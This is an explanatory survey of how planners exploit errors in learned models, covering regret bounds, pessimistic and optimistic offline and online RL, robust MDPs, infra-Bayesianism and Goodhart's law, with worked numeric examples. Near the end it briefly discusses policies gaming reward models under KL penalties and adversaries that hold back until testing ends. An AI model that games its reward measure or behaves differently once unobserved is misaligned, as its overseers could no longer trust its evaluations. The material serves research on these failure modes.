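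The bound shows why run length involves a trade-off, but it can still be too loose to guarantee that the resulting policy performs well. Suppose γ is 0.99, R is 1, p is 0.1 and m is 0.05. The best run length is 69 steps, which lowers the bound on the loss from 2,000 to about 1,690. No policy can be worth more than 100, so this bound doesn't rule out even the worst policy.

Short runs worked well in experiments. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened runs from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and the model was too inaccurate for runs of 500 steps. Across the tasks, the models tended to underestimate the policies' real returns, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates.

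MBPO keeps collecting real data, which helps correct its errors. Offline methods that use short runs cannot correct errors this way and can suffer from the edge-of-reach problem.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) presents a later method that varies the length of each simulated run to keep it within a restricted set of states. It similarly guarantees that a large enough improvement in simulation implies an improvement in reality, but this guarantee is for real runs that start from the same states as the simulated ones.

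### Why some rankings are almost always wrong

The simulation lemma concerns the size of the model's errors, but a planner mainly needs the model to rank policies correctly. The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* implies that, if the planner can choose from a rich enough set of policies, almost every imperfect model is exploitable, meaning that it reverses the true order of at least one pair of them.

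A set of policies is rich enough if it contains a randomised policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The only exceptions are models in which all the policies have the same ranking as in reality, and cases where every policy has the same value in the model or in reality.

Suppose a music policy has two adjustable probabilities, x for playing a new song in the morning and y for playing one in the evening. Near the current policy, the true value rises by 2 per unit of x and 1 per unit of y. In the model, it rises by 1 per unit of x and 2 per unit of y. The model correctly predicts that raising either probability helps. But if we raise x by 0.01 and lower y by 0.01, the true value rises by 0.01 while the model's estimate falls by 0.01, so the model ranks the new policy below the old one, even though the new one is better.

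Such an adjustment exists unless the direction that improves a policy fastest is exactly the same in the model and in reality. If the directions match for every policy in a small region, the model and reality must rank all policies the same way. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so a match in a small region extends to the whole set.

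Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best. It also holds for policies that are almost but not completely deterministic.

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a small environment. The paper shows that the conditions which guarantee a safe imperfect reward function on a finite set don't guarantee a safe imperfect transition model. In its counterexample, however, every possible transition model ranks the three policies in the same order, so an imperfect model does no harm. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow a model to be imperfect without reversing any ranking.

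A planner can still choose a good plan when its model ranks some policies in the wrong order. If the model reverses two policies worth 2 and 3 but correctly ranks a policy worth 10 at the top, regret is zero. The planner may also choose wrongly between two nearly equal policies and lose little, as in the music example, where the loss is 0.01. The theorem establishes that reversed pairs exist, but not how large the reversals are or whether they affect the planner's choice. It is therefore compatible with the experiments in which policies improved by training in flawed models.

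### The safe horizon

To exclude trivial reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if reality puts one policy ahead by more than ε and the model puts the other ahead by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, a model with correct rewards and a transition error of δ has no such reversal if the effective horizon is at most:

safe horizon = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

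This follows from Lobel and Parr's limit on value error. For a reversal to count, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. That can't happen if the limit is ε or less, and the safe horizon is the horizon at which the limit equals ε.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows a horizon of 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about tenfold. Errors in estimated probabilities typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so reducing the error a hundredfold would take about 10,000 times as much data.

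The comparison depends partly on the fixed tolerance of one unit, which is 9% of the highest possible value when the horizon is 11 but only 1% when it is 101. If we instead tolerate reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible value, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of about 12 and an error of 0.0001 allows about 1,112.

The formula is exact in the worst case. Suppose action A always keeps a listener and action B loses them with probability 0.01 at each step, but the model swaps the two actions. With a horizon of 11, always choosing A is worth 11 and always choosing B is worth 10. The planner chooses B and gets 1 less than it could have, which equals the tolerance. With a horizon of 100, it would miss almost half the possible value.

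Within the safe horizon, the simulation lemma guarantees that regret is at most twice the tolerance, but regret can still exceed the tolerance itself. If the best plan is really 1.5 better than the chosen one and the model puts the chosen plan ahead by only 0.2, the reversal doesn't count at a tolerance of 1. The regret is still 1.5, which is within the guaranteed limit of 2.

### What data does an offline planner need?

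An offline planner that doesn't adjust its model's estimates for uncertainty may choose any plan, including one that the model overrates for lack of data. Its worst-case regret is therefore small only if the data rule out a large overestimate for every plan. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that such planners have little regret if the dataset makes us certain about the value of every possible policy. In the earlier example of 500 ten-song sessions, about 61% of the possible sequences never occurred, so the data could not meet this condition without assumptions about how sequences resemble each other.

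The paper also proves that pessimistic algorithms, which lower uncertain estimates, don't need data about every policy. If they lower the estimates enough that no policy is overestimated, the only source of regret is underestimating the best policy. That underestimate will be small if the data cover the states and actions that the best policy reaches, even if they cover nothing else.

The data may not cover the best plan either, but the same argument works for any other plan. If the model overestimates no plan, the chosen plan falls short of any other by at most the amount the model underestimates that other plan. Suppose the best plan is worth 10 but has so little data that its cautious estimate is 6, while a well-recorded plan is worth 9 and has an estimate of 8.5. The planner will choose a plan with an estimate of at least 8.5. Since that estimate is not too high, the plan is worth at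 least 8.5, and regret is at most 1.5.

A common measure of coverage compares how often a policy reaches each situation with how often that situation appears in the data. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 20. If 20 is the highest ratio for any situation, the model's average error under the policy is at most 20 times its average error on the data. An average error of 0.01 on the data could therefore be as high as 0.2 under the policy. If the policy reaches a situation that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. Dann and colleagues' bounds include a coverage constant, and their method collects new data partly to reduce it.

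### Online learning can test its overestimates

An online planner can benefit from high estimates. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add up regret over many rounds of planning and acting. If the planner's estimate for its chosen policy is always at least the true value of the best policy, total regret is at most total disappointment.

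Disappointment tends to shrink because the planner keeps acting on its overestimates. Either the chosen policy earns as much as predicted and there is no regret, or it earns less and produces data about the situations where the model was wrong. Acting on optimistic estimates in this way is called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. One well-known algorithm, UCRL (upper-confidence reinforcement learning), follows the policy with the highest value under any model that is statistically plausible given the data so far.

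Uncertainty about an action typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n trials. If the planner loses 1/√n units on the nth trial, its total loss is about 19 units after 100 trials and 199 after 10,000, so a hundred times as many trials produce only about ten times the loss. Likewise, the bounds on total regret for UCRL and similar algorithms grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

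Acting in the real environment doesn't automatically correct an underestimate of a plan's value, because the planner may never try that plan. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, demonstrated this with a simulated pendulum that a motor had to swing upright. Every method succeeded when movement carried no penalty, but when the penalty was large enough, planners that averaged over plausible models left the pendulum hanging. Their estimates of the reward for swinging it up were too uncertain to justify the penalty, so they never tried it and never gathered the data to correct those estimates.

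Curi and colleagues' optimistic method swung the pendulum up reliably. Searching over all plausible models and policies together is usually too hard, so the method lets the planner choose each action and its outcome, as long as the outcome lies within the model's confidence interval. An ordinary planning algorithm can then solve the problem by treating these outcomes as extra actions.

The bound assumes that, with high probability, the real environment stays within the model's suitably scaled confidence intervals for every state and action throughout learning. Curi and colleagues proved that regret grows more slowly than time for Gaussian processes, a class of statistical models that can satisfy this assumption, but they note that neural networks generally don't satisfy it without recalibration. Pacchiano and colleagues found that estimation error caused far more trouble with neural networks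 than in small environments. An optimistic planner with several networks could keep relying on the least accurate one, so that most of the experience it collected for learning was useless or harmful.

Regret can grow slowly over time even if early mistakes are severe. A music service can recover from recommending some bad songs, but a robot may be destroyed in the trial that shows its model was wrong. An offline planner that was similarly optimistic about uncertain plans would keep choosing an overrated one, because it gets no new data to correct its estimate.

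### What worst-case bounds leave out

Bounds based on the largest error don't account for errors that cancel out. If a model's reward estimates are all 0.1 too high and the horizon is 100, its value estimate for every policy is 10 too high. The usual simulation lemma then gives a regret bound of 20, but the real regret is zero because the ranking of policies is unchanged. The bounds also don't account for how some environments dampen errors, and they don't indicate how much a typical plan will lose.

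The largest error is usually unknown as well, because measuring it would require the real transition probabilities for every state and action, including those nobody has tried.

For robots, the measure can be too strict. Suppose a cup will certainly land at one point, but the model predicts with probability 1 that it will land one millimetre away. All of the model's probability is on the wrong state, so δ is 1, the same as if the model had predicted that the cup would land in another room. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon would be only two steps. Dann and colleagues suggest that measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which account for how far apart two outcomes are, often suit continuous environments better. The theorems in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

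All these bounds also assume that the real transition probabilities stay the same whichever policy the system uses. If listeners grow tired of a playlist policy or traders learn to anticipate a trading policy, and the state doesn't record this change, a small error on past data no longer limits the loss.

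## Does planning for the worst case solve the problem?

A planner can guard against overrated plans by judging each plan under the least favourable model that fits the data. *Robust planning* starts from a set of plausible models, known as an *uncertainty set*. It chooses the policy π whose lowest value under any model m in the set is highest:

max over π of [ min over m of V(π, m) ]

Researchers call this the *max-min* objective. Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Plan A is worth 12, 8 and 5 under them, and plan B is worth 6 under all three. A Bayesian planner picks A, which averages 8.7, but a robust planner picks B, because its worst case is 6 and A's is 5. The probabilities don't affect the robust planner's choice, which depends only on which models are in the set.

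If the set contains the true model, the chosen plan is worth at least its worst-case value, so disappointment can't be positive. But the worst-case value is often a poor forecast. If plan A were the only one available, the planner would predict 5 and get 8.7 on average. Robust planning can also cause large regret, since choosing B loses 6 if the first model is true.

### Why uncertainty sets treat each state separately

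Checking every policy against every model is usually too expensive. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed how to plan robustly one step at a time. Their *robust Markov decision process* has a set of possible next-state probabilities for each state and action. The planner calculates:

worst-case value of an action = reward + γ × (lowest average value of the next state under any probabilities in the set)

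The algorithm picks the action with the highest result in each state, then repeats the calculation with the new values until they converge. Apart from the search for the lowest average, this is ordinary value iteration.

The method assumes that the probabilities in one state don't restrict the probabilities in any other, a property called *rectangularity*. The planner can then find the worst case for each state separately. Without this assumption, a single model has to account for the whole path, but a step-by-step calculation may combine probabilities that don't occur together in any one model. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that robust planning with general uncertainty sets is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

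Rectangularity makes the planner more cautious than its evidence warrants. Suppose a listener likes either new songs or old ones, but the service doesn't know which. The listener always continues after a song of the preferred kind and has an 80% chance of continuing after the other kind. A playlist with five songs of each kind has a 33% chance of keeping either type of listener to the end. A rectangular set also allows a listener who dislikes both kinds, which lowers the worst-case chance to 11%.

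An uncertainty set can also be too narrow, particularly when other people respond to the plan. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, give the example of a self-driving car whose aggressive merge into a busy lane may provoke another driver to block it. They argue that a fixed set around a standard model can't represent such reactions. The max-min objective does let the worst model differ between plans, so it covers any reaction within the set. But a set based on past traffic may leave out reactions that no earlier car provoked.

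Ganguly and colleagues instead treat the other driver as an adversary with its own policy. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but their method requires new trials and a model with reliable error estimates. Their bound on regret also grows exponentially with episode length.

### Robust averages

*Distributionally robust optimisation* applies the max-min objective to the probability distribution behind a dataset. Picking the decision with the highest sample average invites the optimiser's curse, because the same sample both selects the decision and scores it. The robust method scores each decision by the lowest average it could have under any distribution close to the sample. One version can change only the weights on the recorded outcomes. With a common measure of closeness, its score is approximately:

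robust average = sample average − k × standard deviation / √n

Here n is the number of observations, and k is larger when the method allows distributions further from the sample.

Suppose a shop has 100 days of data and sets k to 2. Pricing plan A would have earned an average of 12 a day with a standard deviation of 20, and plan B an average of 10.5 with a standard deviation of 5. Their robust averages are 8 and 9.5, so the shop picks B. With 10,000 days and the same figures, the robust averages would be 11.6 and 10.4, and the shop would pick A.

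*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites research that justifies this approach as a way of avoiding the optimiser's curse. The approach is best suited to errors from selecting among noisy averages. Reweighting past outcomes cannot introduce an outcome that never occurred, such as a competitor's response to a price the shop has never charged. Other measures of closeness allow new outcomes, but someone has to decide how different from the data those outcomes could be.

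### Penalising uncertain actions

Finding the worst plausible model can be intractable when the models are neural networks. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) avoid this search by using a single model and adding a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step. They prove that, under their assumptions, the resulting total is at least as high as the policy's cost under any plausible model. The penalty has to be large because one wrong prediction can affect every later step. Its weight includes a factor of γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

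Offline reinforcement learning often applies the same idea to rewards. In 2020, Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues introduced MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation), which trains a policy inside a learned model with a reduced reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

MOPO fits several neural networks that each predict a range of possible next states, and it uses the widest range as its measure of uncertainty. The parameter λ sets how strongly MOPO penalises that uncertainty.

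Suppose a music service chooses between a playlist of ten familiar songs and one of ten new songs. Its model predicts that listeners will finish 80% of the familiar songs and 95% of the new ones, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points for each familiar song and 30 for each new one.

| λ | Familiar playlist | New playlist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | New |
| 0.5 | 7.75 | 8.0 | New |
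| 1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Familiar |

The chosen playlist changes when λ passes 0.6. If listeners would have finished only half of the new songs, the stronger penalty gains 3 finished songs. If the model was right about both playlists, the stronger penalty loses 1.5 finished songs. The dataset alone may not show which is the case, so choosing λ is partly a judgement about how much risk to take.

MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning), which Rahul Kidambi, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues published the same year, uses a threshold. If several models disagree about an action by more than the threshold, the simulation moves to an *absorbing state*, which has a low reward and which it can never leave. In the example, with an uncertainty threshold of 0.2, the simulation would enter this state after the new playlist's first song. With a threshold of 0.4, the service would choose the new playlist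 as if there were no penalty.

Conservative Q-learning (Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou and colleagues, 2020) needs no transition model. As it learns the values of actions, it lowers its estimates for actions that the current policy favours and raises them for actions in the dataset. If the adjustment is strong enough and further assumptions hold, the policy's estimated value is on average no higher than its true value. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), Liu, Agarwal and colleagues also made the value updates more conservative, and showed that in certain settings this finds approximately the best policy within the states and actions covered by the data.

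### What the penalty guarantees

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a limit on how much a pessimistic planner can lose. Their planner works backwards from the last step. For each action, it adds the estimated reward to the estimated value of the next state and subtracts a penalty, Γ. It then picks the action with the highest result. Optimistic online planners often add a term of the same form to encourage exploration.

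The theorem requires Γ to be at least as large as the error in the one-step estimate for every state, action and step. When this holds:

regret ≤ 2 × (average total of Γ along the best policy's path)

As the previous section showed, a planner that doesn't overestimate its chosen policy has a regret no larger than the amount by which it underestimates the best one. Here each one-step estimate is off by at most Γ in either direction, so subtracting Γ removes any overestimate but can leave the estimate too low by up to 2Γ. The planner therefore underestimates the best policy by at most 2Γ at each step of that policy's path.

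If Γ is 0.05 at each of the ten steps on the best policy's path, regret is at most 1, even if Γ is 5 everywhere else.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a *bandit*, a decision problem with several actions and no later steps. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and the data include 10,000 trials of it. A hundred other actions are worth 0 and have one trial each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the hundred estimates averages about 2.5, so an ordinary planner almost always picks a worthless action. A pessimistic planner can subtract 3.9/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of trials. This lowers the good action's estimate by only 0.04 and the others by 3.9, so the planner picks a worthless action in fewer than one in a thousand datasets.

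Jin and colleagues give a formula for a valid Γ in environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. They also prove that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee in these environments, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. If the data cover the best policy's path well, recording a hundred times as many episodes reduces the bound about tenfold.

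The guarantee holds however the data collectors chose their actions, but only if the outcomes come from the environment in which the planner will act. Like the earlier bounds, it doesn't cover cases where people react to the new policy.

### When the uncertainty estimate is too low

The penalty has to cover the model's error for every plan the planner considers, not just on average. A pessimistic planner picks the plan with the highest penalised estimate, so it favours plans whose value the model overestimates by the most relative to the penalty. If the uncertainty estimate misses some of the model's errors, the planner will tend to choose plans that those errors make look better than they are.

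Suppose a model correctly predicts that 999 plans are each worth 8, but predicts that another plan is worth 11 when it is really worth 5. It reports an uncertainty of 1 for every plan. If the planner subtracts λ times the uncertainty from each prediction, with λ = 1, the penalised estimates are 7 for the first 999 plans and 10 for the last. The planner picks the last plan and gets 5 instead of 8, even though the penalty was large enough to prevent overestimates for 99.9% of the plans. Raising λ doesn't help, because it lowers every estimate by the same amount.

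Disagreement between models is a common measure of uncertainty, but models fitted to the same data can make the same mistake. Variation between repeated predictions can also understate the error, as it did for Amigo and colleagues' humanoid robot. Researchers can recalibrate uncertainty estimates on held-out data, but data from the same source as the training data contain few of the unfamiliar situations where reliable estimates matter most. Penalties based on disagreement cannot correct edge-of-reach values when the models agree.

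### Is pessimism better than optimism?

Xiao and colleagues compared pessimistic, neutral and optimistic planners in a bandit with a fixed dataset. Each planner picks the action with the highest value of:

average reward in the data + α/√n

A negative α makes the planner pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive α makes it optimistic. Xiao and colleagues proved that all three kinds are *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. This means their regret in the worst environment is close to the lowest any method can achieve.

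The worst environment for a planner depends on how it chooses actions. Suppose one action has been tried thousands of times and is worth 0.5, while another has been tried once and is worth either 0 or 1. A pessimistic planner chooses the first action, and gets 0.5 less than it could have if the second is worth 1. An optimistic planner may choose the second, and gets 0.5 less than it could have if that action is worth 0. The worst-case loss is the same for both, so it gives no reason to prefer either planner.

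They also showed that no planner performs close to optimally in every environment. For any planner, they could construct an environment where another minimax-optimal planner has many times less regret, with no limit on the ratio as the data grow. Pessimism does well when the data contain many trials of at least one good action, while optimism does well when they contain many trials of all the bad actions, because the planner can then rule those out and pick something less familiar.

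The first condition is easier to meet. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, are well tested, the upper limit on regret is lower for the pessimistic planner at least 99.6% of the time. With two actions, one of them well tested, it may be lower only half the time. These figures compare upper limits, but simulations of actual regret showed the same pattern. The calculation assumes the well-tested actions are random, but companies usually collect data while trying to choose well, which should favour pessimism further. Data from a poor policy can favour optimism.

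To compare the planners more formally, Xiao and colleagues divided regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value for someone who already knows which action is best. By this measure, high regret counts against a planner more when the data describe the best action well than when they describe it poorly. In the example of the hundred worthless actions, 10,000 trials allow the best action's value to be estimated with an average error of about 0.008. The neutral planner's regret of 0.5 is about 60 times that error, while the pessimistic planner's average regret is far below it.

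By this measure, the pessimistic planner is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the other two can be arbitrarily worse. This result from Xiao and colleagues explains when pessimism helps, but someone who expects the best action to be missing from the data has little reason to adopt the measure.

### Policies that change course

An offline planner can't collect data during training, but once in use, its policy observes what happens. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that the policy should use these observations. In one example, a robot must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which one, but the robot may misread it. Suppose the robot gives the doors a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of being the unlocked one. A policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation keeps trying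 the first door, so it escapes 40% of the time. A policy that remembers its failures can try the doors from most to least likely until one opens, which takes two attempts on average.

In another example, a driver can take a familiar main road or a shorter side street that rarely appears in the data. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. The side street has a 70% chance of being clear and taking 20 minutes, but otherwise takes 60. A driver who commits to the side street takes 32 minutes on average, which is slower than the main road. If the driver can detect a blockage after 3 minutes and turn back, the side street takes 36 minutes when it is blocked and 24.8 on average. A max-min planner would still choose the main road, because the side street's worst case is 6 minutes longer.

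Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by treating the identity of the true model as a hidden part of the state. Past observations are evidence about which model is true, so the best policy generally depends on them. They prove that in some problems every policy that ignores past observations, however pessimistic, does far worse than the best adaptive policy.

Their algorithm trains several value networks and a policy that can act on any weighting of them. As the policy acts, the algorithm gives less weight to networks whose predictions turn out to be wrong. After training on data from 1,000 mazes, it solved 79% of new mazes, compared with 75% for a conservative version, a gap no larger than the reported variation between training runs. With 200 training mazes, it solved 31%, compared with 23%. The researchers describe the gains on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, as relatively minor,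 probably because the data seldom left several distinct strategies plausible.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that offline training should preserve this flexibility whenever a policy will keep improving through interaction. The argument depends on the policy being able to recover from a first mistake. A driver who finds a street blocked can turn back, but one who drives onto a bridge to test whether it is safe may not survive.

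### Bayesian planning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) develops the Bayesian alternative into a method called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". The paper begins with a two-armed bandit in which each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the dataset contains no pulls of the second. A planner with a strong enough penalty never tries the second arm. A Bayesian planner tries it for a while, then settles on whichever arm seems better.

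Suppose the planner has 100 pulls, uses the first ten to test the second arm, and then chooses correctly. If the second arm pays 90% of the time, the planner earns an average of 90, while the pessimist earns 50. If it pays 10% of the time, the planner earns 46 and the pessimist still earns 50. Testing loses little here because the planner can use what it learns for the remaining 90 pulls.

For larger problems, NEUBAY fits 100 models and trains a policy with a memory to do well on average across them. Each simulated run uses one model throughout, so the policy can learn to recognise which kind of environment it is in. NEUBAY ends a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset, but it doesn't penalise uncertainty.

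In 21 of the 23 tasks with thousand-step episodes, the longest quarter of runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Earlier methods usually stopped runs after a few steps to limit compounding errors, but short runs rely heavily on the estimated value of the final state, which causes the edge-of-reach problem. When γ is 0.99, this estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. When Ni and colleagues made runs stop at a lower level of disagreement, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the real results.

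NEUBAY achieved the highest average score yet reported on 7 of the 33 datasets tested, although only 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. In the scores below, a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Strongest conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
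| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the robot hand and maze tasks, the comparison includes only methods that use a learned transition model. Conservative methods had the best average in every group. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of 7 from middling policies with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 from middling policies with narrow coverage.

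Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects. A weak penalty hardly changed the average score on the 12 D4RL tasks, while the strongest reduced it to 57.4. But on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for low-quality or moderately broad data where the policy can adapt during use, and suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

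The reported results are the best found when two settings were tuned for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. The methods used for comparison follow the same practice, so every score is subject to the optimiser's curse. A system with only a fixed dataset could not choose its settings this way.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) studies worst-case planning by an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent assigns posterior probabilities to a class of world models. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected models. If the probabilities are 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the agent selects two models when β is 0.8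 and three when β is 0.9.

Such an agent might never try anything new, so at each step it can let a mentor (a human or a policy already known to be safe) act instead. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with a high enough β, the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero.

They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if its designers haven't listed the events they are worried about. Past data cannot rule out a model in which such an event leads to the lowest possible reward forever, so an agent that keeps that model in its set will avoid the event.

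Both results assume that the true environment belongs to the agent's class of models. The second also requires the class to include the models that predict disaster, with enough prior probability to remain in the set. Even then, the mentor can cause an unprecedented event, and the agent avoids unprecedented benefits as well as harms.

Wendl and colleagues' method similarly splits control between two policies on real robots. A learning policy explores, and a cautious policy takes over when the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future cost reaches a safety budget. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, an action with a pessimistic future cost estimate of 7 would trigger the handover. They proved that, with high probability, this keeps expected cost within the budget throughout learning, if the model's error estimates are reliable and the cautious policy is safe to begin with.

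### Infra-Bayesianism

Ordinary Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the planner's models is exactly right, which is implausible when the environment is more complicated than the planner. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of posts in 2020, uses hypotheses that describe the environment only in part. For example, a hypothesis might be that a listener finishes at least 60% of jazz tracks, with nothing specified about other music. Each hypothesis corresponds to the set of all environments in which it is true. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value over that set, and it can assign probabilities to several such hypotheses.

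Worst-case planning can become inconsistent when new information arrives. Suppose a music service knows that a listener is commuting with probability 1/3 and is otherwise working or at home, with unknown probabilities. The service must decide now which song to play if it learns that the listener isn't at home. Song A succeeds only if the listener is commuting, and song B only if the listener is working. If the listener is at home, the service succeeds whichever song it chose.

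In advance, song A guarantees a success rate of only 1/3, because the listener may never be at home. Song B guarantees 2/3, because it succeeds whether the listener is working or at home. But suppose the service then learns that the listener isn't at home, updates each possible distribution by Bayes' rule and looks for the worst case again. A still guarantees 1/3, but B might never succeed, so the service abandons its plan to play B and plays A.

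Infra-Bayesianism avoids this reversal by also recording, for each distribution, how probable the observation was and how much reward the agent expected in the cases that didn't occur. In the example, a distribution in which nobody is working has a high chance of the listener being at home, where the service would have succeeded anyway. Counting those successes restores the original comparison of 1/3 with 2/3, so the service stays with song B.

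Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a setting of this kind, in which each arm has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. For certain classes of hypotheses that resemble linear bandits, it gives an algorithm and proves a bound on its regret relative to the best reward that any arm can guarantee. The guarantee holds only if at least one hypothesis in the class is true, and its strength depends on how much that hypothesis rules out. In the music example, the agent could count on listeners finishing 60% of jazz tracks, but the hypothesis would guarantee nothing about a playlist without jazz.

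## Does it help to search less hard for the best plan?

Robust and pessimistic planners change how they score plans, but they still look for the highest score. A planner can instead keep its scores and search less hard, by comparing fewer plans or accepting one that scores well enough. This improves the plan only if further search would lower the true value of the planner's choice. If further search would raise the true value but raise the predicted value more, stopping early makes the prediction more accurate but the plan worse.

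### Light and heavy tails

Suppose each estimate is a plan's true value plus an independent error, and the true value and the error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan's true value is then on average half its estimate, by the shrinkage formula.

| Plans compared | Average estimate of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
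| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

Disappointment and true value both more than triple between the first row and the last. A planner that stopped at ten plans to avoid disappointment would give up more than two-thirds of the true value it could have obtained.

The result changes if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the errors follow a common example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the true values are still normal. Plans estimated at 3 then have a true value of about 1.0 on average, those estimated at 10 about 0.4, and those estimated at 100 about 0.04. A true value of even 10 practically never occurs, while an error above 100 occurs about once in a million plans, so an estimate of 100 is almost certainly due to error. As the planner compares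 more plans, the true value of its choice therefore rises at first and then falls back towards the average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more generally that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. If errors are independent of true values, a heavy tail can at worst make the chosen plan about as good as one picked at random. Harder search can do worse than random only when high estimates go with low true values, as when a robot's model assigns a high reward to a movement that never grasps the box.

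### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high measure also selects for error. This is the optimiser's curse, and it covers both the light-tailed and the heavy-tailed example.
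- *Extremal*: the highest scores lie in situations unlike those in which the measure tracked the goal. Planning into poorly covered situations is a case of this.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together without the first causing the second. Listeners who make many playlists may keep their subscriptions longer, but prompting everyone to make playlists may not keep anyone.
- *Adversarial*: other people manipulate the measure for their own ends, as when an artist pays for fake plays. This is one of the ways in which people can react to a plan.

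*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that as optimisation increases, regressional effects tend to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial ones. Adversaries also have a reason to hold back until testing is over. If this is right, good results from a weak search are poor evidence that a stronger search will also do well.

### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Developers of language models often limit optimisation with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, and subtract a penalty for behaving differently from the original model:

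objective = average reward − β × divergence

β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's answers, where P is the probability of an answer under the new model and Q its probability under the original.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence close to zero, yet are no more useful than the original model.

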